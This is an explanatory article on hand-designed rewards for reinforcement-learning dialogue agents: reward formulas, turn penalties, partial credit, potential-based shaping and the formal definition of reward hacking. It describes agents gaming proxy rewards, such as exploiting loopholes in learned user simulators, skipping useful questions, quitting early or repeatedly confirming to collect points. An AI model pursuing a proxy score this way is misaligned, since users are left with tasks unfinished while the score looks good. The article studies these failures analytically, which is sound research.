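# Hand-Designed Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents and Their Gap to Real Task Success

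## How a dialogue agent is trained and what counts as success

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person over several turns to complete a specific task, such as finding a restaurant, booking cinema tickets or changing a flight. Developers have built such agents for decades, at first with hand-written rules and later with machine learning. In one approach, reinforcement learning, the agent practises on many conversations and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each. A researcher usually writes the scoring rule by hand, using features of the conversation that a program can check. A reward defined this way is called a designed reward. High scores often accompany completed tasks, but an agent can also score high without completing the task, or complete it and score low.

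### One restaurant conversation

*A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) includes logs from an agent that helps people choose among 99 restaurants in Cambridge, England. In one log, the user asks for Indonesian food. The agent replies that there are no Indonesian restaurants and offers to look for something else, so the user asks for Indian food. There are nine Indian restaurants, so the agent asks which side of town the user prefers. The user says east, and the agent suggests Sitar Tandoori. The user asks for the address and phone number, and thanks the agent after getting both.

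Slots are the fields that a task needs. Informable slots hold the constraints a user can give, which for the Cambridge agent are food, price range and area. Requestable slots hold facts a user can ask for once the agent has proposed a restaurant. The Cambridge agent has six: address, phone number, postcode and the three informable slots, since a user may well ask what part of town a restaurant is in. In this log, the user specified food and area, left the price open and requested two facts.

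After each user sentence, the agent updates its belief state, a running estimate of what the user wants that assigns a probability to every possible value of every informable slot. "How about Indian?" should move most of the probability in the food slot from Indonesian to Indian. The agent then builds a database query from the most probable value in each slot and marks every restaurant as matching or not. If several match, it picks one at random and keeps it for as long as it matches. The policy, usually a trained model, chooses the agent's next action based on the number of matches, the belief state and an encoding of the user's last sentence. Finally, another component turns that action into a sentence with blanks and fills them from the restaurant's database entry.

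Wen and colleagues counted a conversation as successful if the agent offered a restaurant that matched the user's assigned task and also answered every request. A version of the agent without any component for tracking requests still offered a matching restaurant in 89.7% of test conversations, but it succeeded in only 30.6% because it often left requests unanswered.

### Learning from reward

That agent learned by imitating about 680 conversations between people, without a reward. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* that the people an agent imitates may not have behaved optimally, and that copying them one reply at a time ignores how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. In reinforcement learning, the agent has no model answers to copy and learns only from the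 score.

In this setting a policy gives, for each state of the conversation, a probability for each available action: ask about the area, confirm the food type, offer a restaurant, say goodbye. The aim of training is a policy whose conversations collect as much reward as possible on average. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, describe two families of methods. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action and then prefers the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and the simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ after each conversation in the direction

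$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\; G_t, \qquad G_t = \sum_{h \ge t} \gamma^{h-t} r_h .$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$ is the probability of the agent's action at turn t, $r_h$ is the reward at turn h, and γ is a discount (0.99 in the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues) that makes later rewards count slightly less. $G_t$ is the total discounted reward from turn t onwards. The update makes the action more probable in that state if $G_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

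Suppose the Cambridge agent had been trained this way, with 20 points for a success, a deduction of 1 for every exchange and no discount. The log has five exchanges. The agent asked about the side of town in the second, when four deductions and the 20 points were still to come, so the question gets a weight of 16. If the conversation had failed at the same length, the weight would have been −4. The formula weights each action by the rewards that follow, whether or not the action contributed to the success. A pointless question in the same successful conversation would therefore also become more likely. Only an average over many conversations, some with the pointless question and some without, can separate it from a useful one.

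### Why a program plays the user

In the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues, each algorithm trained on 4,000 conversations for each of ten random seeds on each of 18 tasks, a total of 720,000 conversations per algorithm. Few research groups could pay people to hold that many conversations, so researchers use a user simulator, a program that plays the user.

*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used user simulator for cinema bookings. It starts each conversation by drawing a goal from a file. The goal consists of constraints (this film, this theatre, 9 pm, two tickets) and things to find out. The simulator keeps an agenda, a stack of things still to say, and adds or removes items after each agent action. To imitate faulty language understanding, an error model can drop a slot or garble its value before it reaches the agent.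 When the agent announces that it is ready to book, the simulator checks the booking against the goal. The conversation succeeds if the agent answered every question and booked the right tickets within the turn limit.

In newer work, a language model often plays the user. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for agents that call software tools, gave a version of GPT-4 written instructions about what to ask for. *T1-Bench* (2026) adds a persona and a profile with details such as name, location and means of payment. These simulators sound more like people than agenda-based ones do, but they also have faults. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) lists three common faults in models trained by imitation: reciting the task description word for word, repeating earlier turns, and switching to the assistant's role halfway through a reply.

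The simulator holds the user's goal, so it can both produce the user's lines and judge whether the dialogue succeeded. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) points out that developers normally don't know real users' goals, so they can't judge success this way with real users. Li, Lipton and colleagues also warned that, during training, an agent can learn to exploit loopholes in a simulator that was itself learned from data, and so be rewarded for success in conversations that failed.

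### The usual reward formulas

A sparse reward comes only at the end of the conversation, while a dense reward also scores individual turns or actions. Most sparse designs include a turn penalty, which deducts a small fixed amount for every exchange to encourage short conversations. Because this penalty is the same whatever the agent does, it doesn't indicate which action was good.

Casanueva and colleagues used a very simple formula. The agent receives 20 for a success or 0 for a failure, minus the number of turns, with a limit of 25 turns. A second family of formulas bases the success and failure amounts on the turn limit L. The agent receives 2L for a success, loses L for a failure, and loses 1 for each turn. *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used this with L = 60 for trips that combine a flight and a hotel. *Rethinking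 Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2020) used it with L = 40 as the hand-written baseline when comparing training methods.

Success can also be graded. The film-search agent in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) returns a list of five results. It earns 2 points if the right film is first, falling in equal steps to 0.4 if it is fifth. It loses 1 point for a failure and 0.1 for each turn.

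The reward scales differ so much that the raw numbers are hard to compare. One way to compare them is to score a five-exchange conversation under each formula, then calculate how many turn penalties equal the difference between the rewards for success and failure.

| Formula | Success in 5 exchanges | Failure in 5 exchanges | Difference, in turn penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for success, −1 per turn | 15 | −5 | 20 |
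| 2L, −L, −1 per turn, with L = 40 | 75 | −45 | 120 |
| 2L, −L, −1 per turn, with L = 60 | 115 | −65 | 180 |
| Graded by rank (right film first), −0.1 per turn | 1.5 | −1.5 | 30 |

The same one-point penalty per turn therefore weighs nine times as heavily against success in the first row as in the third. Under the first formula, a success that takes 22 turns scores lower than a failure that ends after one.

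Partial credit rewards an agent for completing part of a task. For the Indian restaurant in the east, a designer might give a quarter point each for the right food, the right area, the address and the phone number, so an agent that forgets the phone number still gets 0.75. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) gives nothing for partly completed tasks. The argument for partial credit is that it speeds up learning. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) argues that in long conversations covering several domains, an agent that gets a single reward at the end may be unable to work out which actions led to it. The paper proposes a dense reward, which is positive on any turn when the agent asks about a slot for the first time, successfully offers an entity such as a restaurant, or correctly answers everything the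 user has just asked, and negative on any other turn.

Agents that call software tools need a different check, since their work consists of changes to a database, such as cancelling an order or moving a seat. *τ-bench* multiplies two factors, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contained all the information the user needed. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this common practice final-state evaluation and notes that it has the advantage of accepting any route to the right end state, however unusual, but that it therefore does not measure efficiency or how the agent treated the user. This kind of check began as a way to test agents, but it can also serve as a training reward because it gives each conversation a score. It relies on the stored end state being correct.

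### Four things called success

Papers in this field use the word "success" for at least four things, and an agent can have one without the others.

The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm tries to increase. The evaluation label is a yes or no for each conversation, which researchers report as a success rate. Li, Lipton and colleagues observed that high reward, success and short conversations are strongly correlated. This is generally true, but in the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues, reward and success rate ranked two algorithms differently. On the Cambridge restaurant tasks, GP-SARSA succeeded in 94.4% of conversations and DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, in 91.3%, yet DQN had the higher average reward, 11.3 against 10.9. The reward formula implies that DQN's conversations averaged about seven turns against eight for GP-SARSA, which more than offset its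 lower success rate.

Objective success is an evaluation label that a program computes from the assigned goal and the conversation log. People still have to decide what the program counts as success. In the cinema simulator, a user sometimes wants a showing that does not exist, and the agent correctly says that no ticket is available. Li, Lipton and colleagues recorded this as a failure because no ticket was booked, though they conceded that one could argue the opposite and thought the choice made little difference when comparing algorithms. The Cambridge conversation about the Indonesian restaurant raises a similar problem. It fails if scored against the user's opening request but succeeds if scored against the last goal, which is the rule in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces*.

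Subjective success is the user's own judgment of whether the conversation succeeded, which researchers collect by asking. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* reproduces a conversation that the user rated a success because he got everything he asked for, but that failed on the objective measure because the agent never mentioned the address. Presumably the address was on his task sheet and he forgot to ask for it. Even so, the objective measure is not obviously more accurate than his rating.

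The fourth sense of success is whether the user got what they needed. Users can be mistaken about this. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* cannot see the agent's exchanges with the database, and neither can a real customer on the phone to an airline, who may be told that a flight has been changed and learn only at the airport that it has not. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021) add in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that goals shift during a conversation, that an expert may call a task resolved with less detail than a novice wants, and that a user who ends the conversation has not necessarily got anything out of it. Most trials with people do not measure this fourth sense, because the participants carry out tasks that the experimenters invented. Gao and colleagues therefore regard measurements on actual users, who arrive with their own tasks, as more reliable, though they risk giving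 those users a bad experience.

### Two measures of distance

Two quantities make the distance between these senses measurable. For the first, take an oracle reward, a training reward equal to the success label used in evaluation: 1 for success, 0 for failure. Train one agent on it and an otherwise identical agent on the designed reward, then test both with the same label. The training gap is

training gap = success rate with the oracle reward − success rate with the designed reward.

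Measuring the training gap requires agents that differ only in their reward, because the learning algorithm also affects success. With the same reward, the four algorithms in the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues averaged from 48.6% to 80.7% success across the 18 tasks, so comparing agents from different papers reveals next to nothing about their rewards. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) comes close to the right experiment. One version of its agent received 1 on every turn of a successful conversation and 0 otherwise. Another received 0.1 for each request, −0.5 for each repetition and an amount based on the proportion of tasks completed. A third received the second reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, to rule out the possibility that only the scale mattered. All three beat the agent trained by imitation alone,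 and the plain success reward did best, so the training gap was positive in that experiment. The gap could be negative if successes are so rare early in training that the oracle reward is almost always 0, since the agent with the designed reward may then learn more.

Label disagreement is the share of conversations on which two measures of success differ. Measuring it requires no training, only two ways of judging the same set of conversations. Wen and colleagues reported 83.8% objective success for their best model on recorded conversations and 98% subjective success in 245 live ones. That 14-point gap is not a label disagreement, because the conversations were different. Two measures can also disagree when their success rates match. If 80 out of 100 conversations succeed under each measure, the measures may still differ on as many as 40.

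The training gap measures how much success, by a given label, is lost because of the choice of reward. Label disagreement measures how far a verdict depends on who or what is judging. A small value of one is little evidence about the other. An agent trained on the evaluation label has a training gap of zero by definition, even if its users reject a third of the conversations labeled successful. Conversely, a designed reward can score many individual conversations oddly, for instance by giving slow successes lower scores, and still produce an agent that succeeds as often as one trained on the oracle.

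## Why a reward with enough signal can favour the wrong behaviour

An agent trained on the oracle reward has a training gap of zero, but researchers use other rewards because this one carries almost no information while the agent is still bad at the task. Suppose a user has three constraints and two requests, and a beginner agent gets each of the five right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about once in 412 conversations. In the basic form of REINFORCE, the agent learns nothing from the other 411, because every $G_t$ is 0 in a conversation that earns 0, which leaves the policy unchanged.

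If the same agent earns a point for each correct constraint, it scores at least one point in 66% of conversations, and better attempts score more. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) calls the shortage of reward a significant concern when an agent learns from real users, who have to sit through its failures. But partial credit also rewards incomplete work, and the designer has to choose by how much. *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2018) notes that it is hard to design a reward that gives an agent enough signal and also matches the final objective.

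### Pricing incomplete work

Liu and Lane trained a restaurant agent on several rewards, including a typical partial-credit rule. At the end of the conversation, the agent earns 1 point for each informable slot it has estimated correctly. If all are correct, it also earns 1 point for each request it has handled. Their success label, like that of Wen and colleagues, requires everything to be right. For the user with three constraints and two requests, the maximum is 5 points, and only a successful conversation earns it.

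One agent always gets the three constraints right and answers one request but never answers the other. It earns 4 points per task and never succeeds. A second agent succeeds with probability p, which earns 5 points, and otherwise gets all three constraints wrong, which earns nothing, so it averages 5p points. The first agent has the higher average when p is below 0.8, so an agent that completes 79 tasks out of 100 ranks below one that completes none.

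Getting all three constraints wrong is an extreme failure. If the second agent's failures earn f points on average, it averages 5p + f(1 − p) overall and overtakes the first agent once p exceeds (4 − f)/(5 − f).

| How the second agent fails | Points per failure | Success rate needed to overtake the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three constraints wrong | 0 | 80% |
| One constraint wrong | 2 | 67% |
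| Constraints right, both requests missed | 3 | 50% |
| Constraints right, one request missed | 4 | Anything above 0% |

The misranking disappears in the last row, where both agents fail in the same way. It is worst when one agent fails narrowly and the other fails completely.

A perfect conversation still scores highest under this rule, so an agent that completed every task would rank first under both the designed reward and the oracle. But the rule can misrank imperfect agents, which are the only agents a learning algorithm compares for most of training. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its conversations and misses one request in each of the others, for an average of 4.5 points. If a policy change raised success to 60% but left one constraint wrong in each remaining conversation, the average would fall to 3.8. Learning from the designed reward would therefore move the agent away from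 a change that completes ten more tasks in every hundred.

Rescaling the points, for example by dividing them all by five, leaves the threshold at 0.8 because both agents' scores change by the same factor. A bonus of 15 points for completing the task lowers the threshold to 0.2, because the second agent then averages 20p, and the beginner agent still earns its points for single constraints. No finite bonus lowers the threshold to zero, though, and a large one makes the rare successes dominate the updates, which brings back some of the noise that partial credit was meant to reduce.

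### What an extra question has to earn

The turn penalty causes a different kind of error. Let S be the difference between the rewards for success and failure, measured in turn penalties. An agent that could make an offer now, with probability p of success, is considering one more question that would raise the probability to p′. The question costs one turn penalty and gains (p′ − p)S. Ignoring discounting, it pays only if

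$$p' - p > \frac{1}{S}.$$

When S is 20, as in the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues, the question has to raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) varied S on six search tasks in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* and settled on 47 for two of them, which lowers the threshold to 2.1 points. In the 2020 comparison of training methods by Li and colleagues, S is 120 for the hand-written baseline, and the threshold is 0.8 points.

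Suppose an immediate offer succeeds 90% of the time and confirming the area first would raise this to 94%. At S = 20, the immediate offer is worth 18 and asking first is worth 17.8. The best policy under this reward is therefore to skip the question, which lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points. More training can't correct this, because skipping the question maximises the reward. At S = 47 or S = 120, the best policy is to ask first.

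The same reasoning limits how much success a turn penalty can cost. Let D be the best policy under the designed reward and O any other policy, such as one trained on the oracle, and let T be the average number of exchanges. D scores at least as high as O under the designed reward, so $S p_D - T_D \ge S p_O - T_O$, and therefore

$$p_O - p_D \le \frac{T_O - T_D}{S}.$$

If the oracle agent talks for three exchanges longer than D on average, its success rate can be at most 15 percentage points higher than D's at S = 20 and at most 2.5 points higher at S = 120. The real difference may be much smaller. These limits hold only if D is the best policy under its reward. If training has not reached that policy, the difference can be larger.

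Discounting further discourages the agent from asking another question. With a discount of 0.99, the 5-point threshold rises to about 6 points for an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time, because the extra question delays the success reward by one turn. A discounted oracle reward also favours shorter dialogues, even though it has no turn penalty. Liu and Lane used a discount of 0.95. At that rate, an agent with a 90% chance of success gains from another question only if its chance rises to at least 94.7%. That increase of 4.7 points is close to the 5 points required under an explicit turn penalty at S = 20.

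Whether a high hurdle is a mistake depends on the user. People value short conversations, and 1/S sets how much their chance of success must rise to justify one more exchange. Requiring a five-point gain may be reasonable when someone is looking for a restaurant and absurd when they are changing a flight. Ultes and colleagues describe problems with valuing success too much or too little. If success is worth too much, the agent has little reason to avoid irritating actions, such as asking the user to repeat something, as long as the conversation ends well. If it is worth too little, the agent may offer unsuitable results before it has found out what the user wants.

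In the extreme case, the policy that earns the most reward is to end the conversation immediately. The idea of minimising a conversation's cost goes back to early work at Bell Labs. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, treated dialogue design as optimising an objective function with terms for the aspects of a conversation that matter in an application. They showed that, with some further assumptions, a dialogue system becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step.

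Lecture notes on dialogue systems from MIT OpenCourseWare use a small example in which an agent has to obtain a day and a month, either separately or with one combined question. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each exchange, 10 for each wrong value and w for each empty field, and the agent mishears each value 20% of the time after a combined question and 5% of the time after a separate one. The combined question then has an expected penalty of 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 5, and two separate questions have an expected penalty of 2 + 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 3. Closing the conversation without asking anything has a penalty of 2w, so if w is below 1.5, this policy has the lowest expected penalty. A designer could choose such a w without noticing, since each weight looks harmless on its own.

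The usual success formula has the same property for a weak agent. At S = 20, an agent that needs eight exchanges per attempt and succeeds with probability p averages 20p − 8, while ending the conversation after one exchange and failing earns −1. The attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 35% of the time. At S = 120, the threshold is about 6%. Early in training, when few attempts succeed, an agent with a small S can therefore learn to give up quickly before it learns how to succeed.

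### Dense rewards that preserve the ranking

Researchers outside dialogue have long known that intermediate rewards can mislead an agent. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal, where the designer adds a reward for staying balanced. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Similarly, a dialogue agent that earned a point for each confirmation could confirm the same food type repeatedly until it reached the turn limit.

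Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of additional reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, for example as an estimate of how far the task has progressed. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

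where γ is the discount. This is potential-based reward shaping. The proof that it is harmless is short. Over a conversation of T turns, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero, only −Φ(s₁) remains. The agent doesn't control the state in which a conversation starts, so every policy's average reward shifts by the same amount. This preserves the best policy and, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) also state, the whole ordering of policies. Preserving the ordering is more useful for dialogue, because partial credit goes wrong by misranking imperfect agents.

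Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other form of additional reward changes the best policy under some transition probabilities and rewards, so a designer who knows nothing more about the task cannot be sure it is safe. In a particular task, other changes to the reward may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

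To apply this to the restaurant conversation, let Φ be the number of constraints and requests the agent has handled correctly so far, let γ be 1, and let the underlying reward be the oracle. The agent that always forgets a request gains 4 points during the conversation. When the conversation ends, the potential drops from 4 to 0, so the agent loses those 4 points and finishes with 0. In a successful conversation, an agent gains 5 points, loses them at the end, and keeps the 1 point for success. The average reward now equals the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 79% of the time ranks far above one that never does.

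Ordinary slot credits leave out the final deduction, so the agent keeps its 4 points after a failure. This is equivalent to giving the end state a potential of 4, and the threshold is again 0.8. The per-turn rule in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* has the same fault because the agent never returns the credit it collects. A turn penalty, by contrast, fails because its total is the number of turns, which depends on what the agent does along the way and doesn't cancel.

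Changing the environment's own reward can change the best policy, but does not always do so. The turn penalty changes it in the example with the confirmation question. Under the partial-credit rule, a perfect agent still scores highest where one is possible. Su and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that modifying this reward, unlike shaping, also modifies the best policy.

In REINFORCE, shaping with this guarantee changes the return from turn t onwards from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The subtracted amount is the same for every action the agent could have taken in that state, so the average update over many conversations is the same as without shaping. The updates may be less noisy, but on average the beginner agent that succeeds once in 412 conversations gets no new information about which actions to prefer. In this method, the additional signal from partial credit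 and its misranking both come from the points that an agent keeps after a failure.

Methods that learn from one turn to the next can benefit more. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action partly from its estimate for the next state, so a rise in potential affects the estimate immediately and can steer exploration. Müller and Kudenko show that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit without changing the preferences the potential encodes.

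### Shaping with a learned potential

A potential that counts correct slots requires the user's goal, which is unavailable with real users. Su and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence while keeping a running memory of it, to supply the potential. Its input at each turn was the agent's belief state, the user's and the agent's latest actions, and the turn number. The network output a number at every turn, and they trained it to minimise the squared difference between the sum of those numbers and the conversation's total reward. This spread one final score over the individual turns. They then used each turn's output as the potential in the shaping formula, with belief states in place of ordinary states, an extension that Eck and colleagues had justified earlier.

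They tested this on about 150 Cambridge restaurants. The underlying reward was 20 points for success and −1 per turn, and the learning algorithm was GP-SARSA, which, like Q-learning, updates its estimates from turn to turn. In simulation, with errors in 15% of what the agent understood, they compared three agents over the first 1,000 training conversations: one without shaping, one with a hand-written potential that used knowledge of the user's task, and one with the network. Both forms of shaping sped up learning, and the network did better than the hand-written potential, even though it didn't need the user's goal once trained. A network trained on 1,000 simulated conversations predicted rewards about as well as one trained on 18,000.

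Su and colleagues then trained agents from scratch with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Over 400 conversations, the shaped agent learned faster early on. This is useful evidence that feedback can be made denser without slot credits, but it concerns only learning speed. The learning curves show average reward, and the human results average over only three policies per condition. Shaping also preserves the underlying reward's ranking of policies. If that reward gives 20 points for success and −1 per turn, it still favours a policy that skips any question that raises the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points.

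The experiment also doesn't exactly match the theorem's setting. The network's output depends on the conversation history as well as the current belief state, so the cancellation works only if the whole history is treated as the state. The potential must also be zero at the end of the conversation, a condition the paper doesn't discuss.

### When two rewards can rank agents in opposite orders

Designers rarely use potential-based rewards exclusively, so it would be useful to know whether some other imperfect reward is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a precise form. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

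$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, they are unhackable, and a move that raises one can never lower the other. Ties are allowed.

Their introductory example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the designer writes a proxy for it. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it never reverses the true ranking of two outcomes. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is higher for those two. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value between rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives 1 for each, any two rooms are worth more than any one room under both rewards. But if the third room is worth 3, it is worth more than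 the other two together, and the proxy ranks it below them.

Under this definition, the partial-credit rule and the success label are hackable, because they rank two agents in opposite orders: the agent that always scores 4 and any agent from the first row of the table with p between 0 and 0.8. The reversal appears only in averages. In single conversations with this user, every success scores 5 and every failure scores less, so a designer who checks the rule by reading individual logs will find nothing wrong.

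The main theorem shows why averages are so much harder to get right. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it has some volume in the space of all policies. Then two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof treats a policy's average reward as a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Unless the rankings agree or one sum is the same for every policy, the two sums increase in different directions, and a set with volume always has room for a small step that raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-best policies doesn't avoid this, because they also form a set with volume, as do policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic.

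For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this result and added a condition: the frequencies with which the policies take their actions must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward that prefers some policies to others can only rise or fall along that line, so any two such rewards either agree completely or conflict. The corrected theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists but doesn't identify one, and a given slot-credit rule may well be hackable.

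The 2026 paper also extends the main theorem from faulty rewards to faulty models of the environment. In dialogue, the user simulator is such a model. Even when the reward is exactly right, the ranking of two policies can reverse because simulated users react differently from real ones. For faulty models, restricting the policies to a finite set does not generally guarantee that a safe but different model exists.

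The theorems are general, but it is less clear how far they apply to real dialogue agents. Skalse and colleagues assumed finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Success in a dialogue depends on the history and on the user's goal. Both can be included in the state, but the agent doesn't see the goal, so it has to treat two users alike if they have said the same things so far. The main theorem needs a set of policies that has volume in the space of all policies, and the policies that meet this restriction have none. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every designed reward for such an agent is hackable. The partial-credit rule is still hackable, as the two agents in the example show directly.

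None of these theorems predicts the size of a training gap. The shaping theorem guarantees an unchanged ranking only for rewards of one form and doesn't measure the damage other rewards do. Hackability depends only on order, so a reward that reverses two agents counts as hackable whether their success differs by a tenth of a point or by eighty points. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may cause no trouble in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings outside dialogue and saw hacking in five. The size of a gap depends on which policies training reaches, how those policies fail and how much another question would have helped them. A designer can't determine any of this from the reward formula.

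*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer would want to know. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs if the policy that is best under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a dialogue agent, the natural reference is the policy it learned by imitation, so the test is whether reinforcement learning made the agent worse. Passing this test is much easier than reaching a training gap of zero. An agent can improve on its imitation-trained policy, and so show no hacking in this sense, while completing far fewer tasks than it would have if trained with the oracle reward.

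## Training experiments with slot-filling agents

Between 2017 and 2023, several research groups trained slot-filling agents, which complete a task by collecting a value for each slot, on more than one reward and compared how often they succeeded. The agents were small by current standards, and the largest used language models from the generation of GPT-2. Most of the training used simulated users. Only two groups included an oracle reward, which is needed to measure a training gap. The others compared designed rewards with each other or with rewards learned from data.

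### Partial credit against all-or-nothing

Liu and Lane made the most direct comparison, using restaurant conversations from the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC2), a research competition. They had 1,612 conversations for training, 506 for development and 1,117 for testing, averaging about eight turns. Users could choose among 91 types of food, five areas and three price ranges.

The agent was a recurrent neural network that updated its estimate of the user's constraints at every turn and then picked an action, such as confirming the food type. It first learned to imitate the DSTC2 conversations. Liu and Lane also trained the user simulator on this data, whereas much earlier work used hand-written rules. The simulator chose its actions partly at random, so two simulated users with the same goal could behave differently. The agent then trained with REINFORCE in conversations of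 up to 20 turns and was updated after every 25 conversations. As before, a conversation succeeded only if every constraint and request was right.

From this common starting point, one agent trained on the partial-credit rule described earlier and another on the oracle reward. Both rewards came at the end of the conversation with no turn penalty, and the discount was the same. The experiment therefore compares partial credit with all-or-nothing credit and provides no evidence about dense rewards.

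After 6,000 training conversations, the agent with the designed reward had gained 4.2%. Liu and Lane write that it fell behind the oracle agent "by a large margin", but they plot the margin without giving a number. An agent with a learned reward gained 7.4%. Liu and Lane treat the oracle agent as an upper bound for the others. If it did finish level with or above the learned-reward agent, it finished at least 3.2% ahead of the designed-reward agent.

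The paper doesn't state whether these percentages are percentage points or relative changes. If they are relative and the starting agent succeeded half the time, the 3.2% difference is only 1.6 percentage points. Even a difference of 3.2 points would be weak evidence, because each success rate on the curves comes from 1,000 simulated conversations, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates can be as high as 2.2 points. The paper also doesn't report how many times each agent was trained, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The "large margin" behind the oracle is more convincing, though it may also come from a single run.

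Liu and Lane normalised the rewards during training but didn't give the formula. Without this, a reward of up to 5 points would have produced much larger updates than a reward of up to 1. But normalising doesn't change which conversations score higher. Their form of REINFORCE subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, so an action becomes more likely when its conversation scores above that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 3 points for a user with three constraints and two requests. A conversation that misses one request earns 4, so every action in it becomes more likely, including the one that ignored the request. Under the oracle reward, the same conversation earns 0, which is below any positive estimate, so those actions become less likely.

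The number of points available also depends on the user's goal. A goal with three constraints and two requests is worth up to 5 points, and a goal with one of each is worth up to 2, so an agent that nearly completes the long goal scores higher than one that fully completes the short one. The agent can't choose its users, so this doesn't change the best policy, but it adds noise that the oracle reward avoids.

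All the agents had already learned by imitation, which helped the oracle because they succeeded often enough for an all-or-nothing reward to be informative. Partial credit is meant for agents that almost never succeed, and the experiment didn't include any.

### A classifier as the reward

The 7.4% gain came from an adversarial reward. Liu and Lane trained a classifier network to estimate the probability that a whole conversation was successful, and used that probability as the agent's reward. They alternated between updating the classifier and updating the agent. The classifier's positive examples came from a pool of successful conversations and its negative examples were the agent's latest conversations, so the agent could score well only by producing conversations that were hard to distinguish from those in the pool.

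This reward depends on the success label. Liu and Lane initially trained the classifier on 500 successful conversations, some from DSTC2 and some simulated, and 500 random ones. With only 100 labelled successes, the classifier's rewards were useless for training, and 250 brought no concrete improvement. The experiment therefore compared a hand-written rule with a reward learned from several hundred examples of what the evaluation counts as success.

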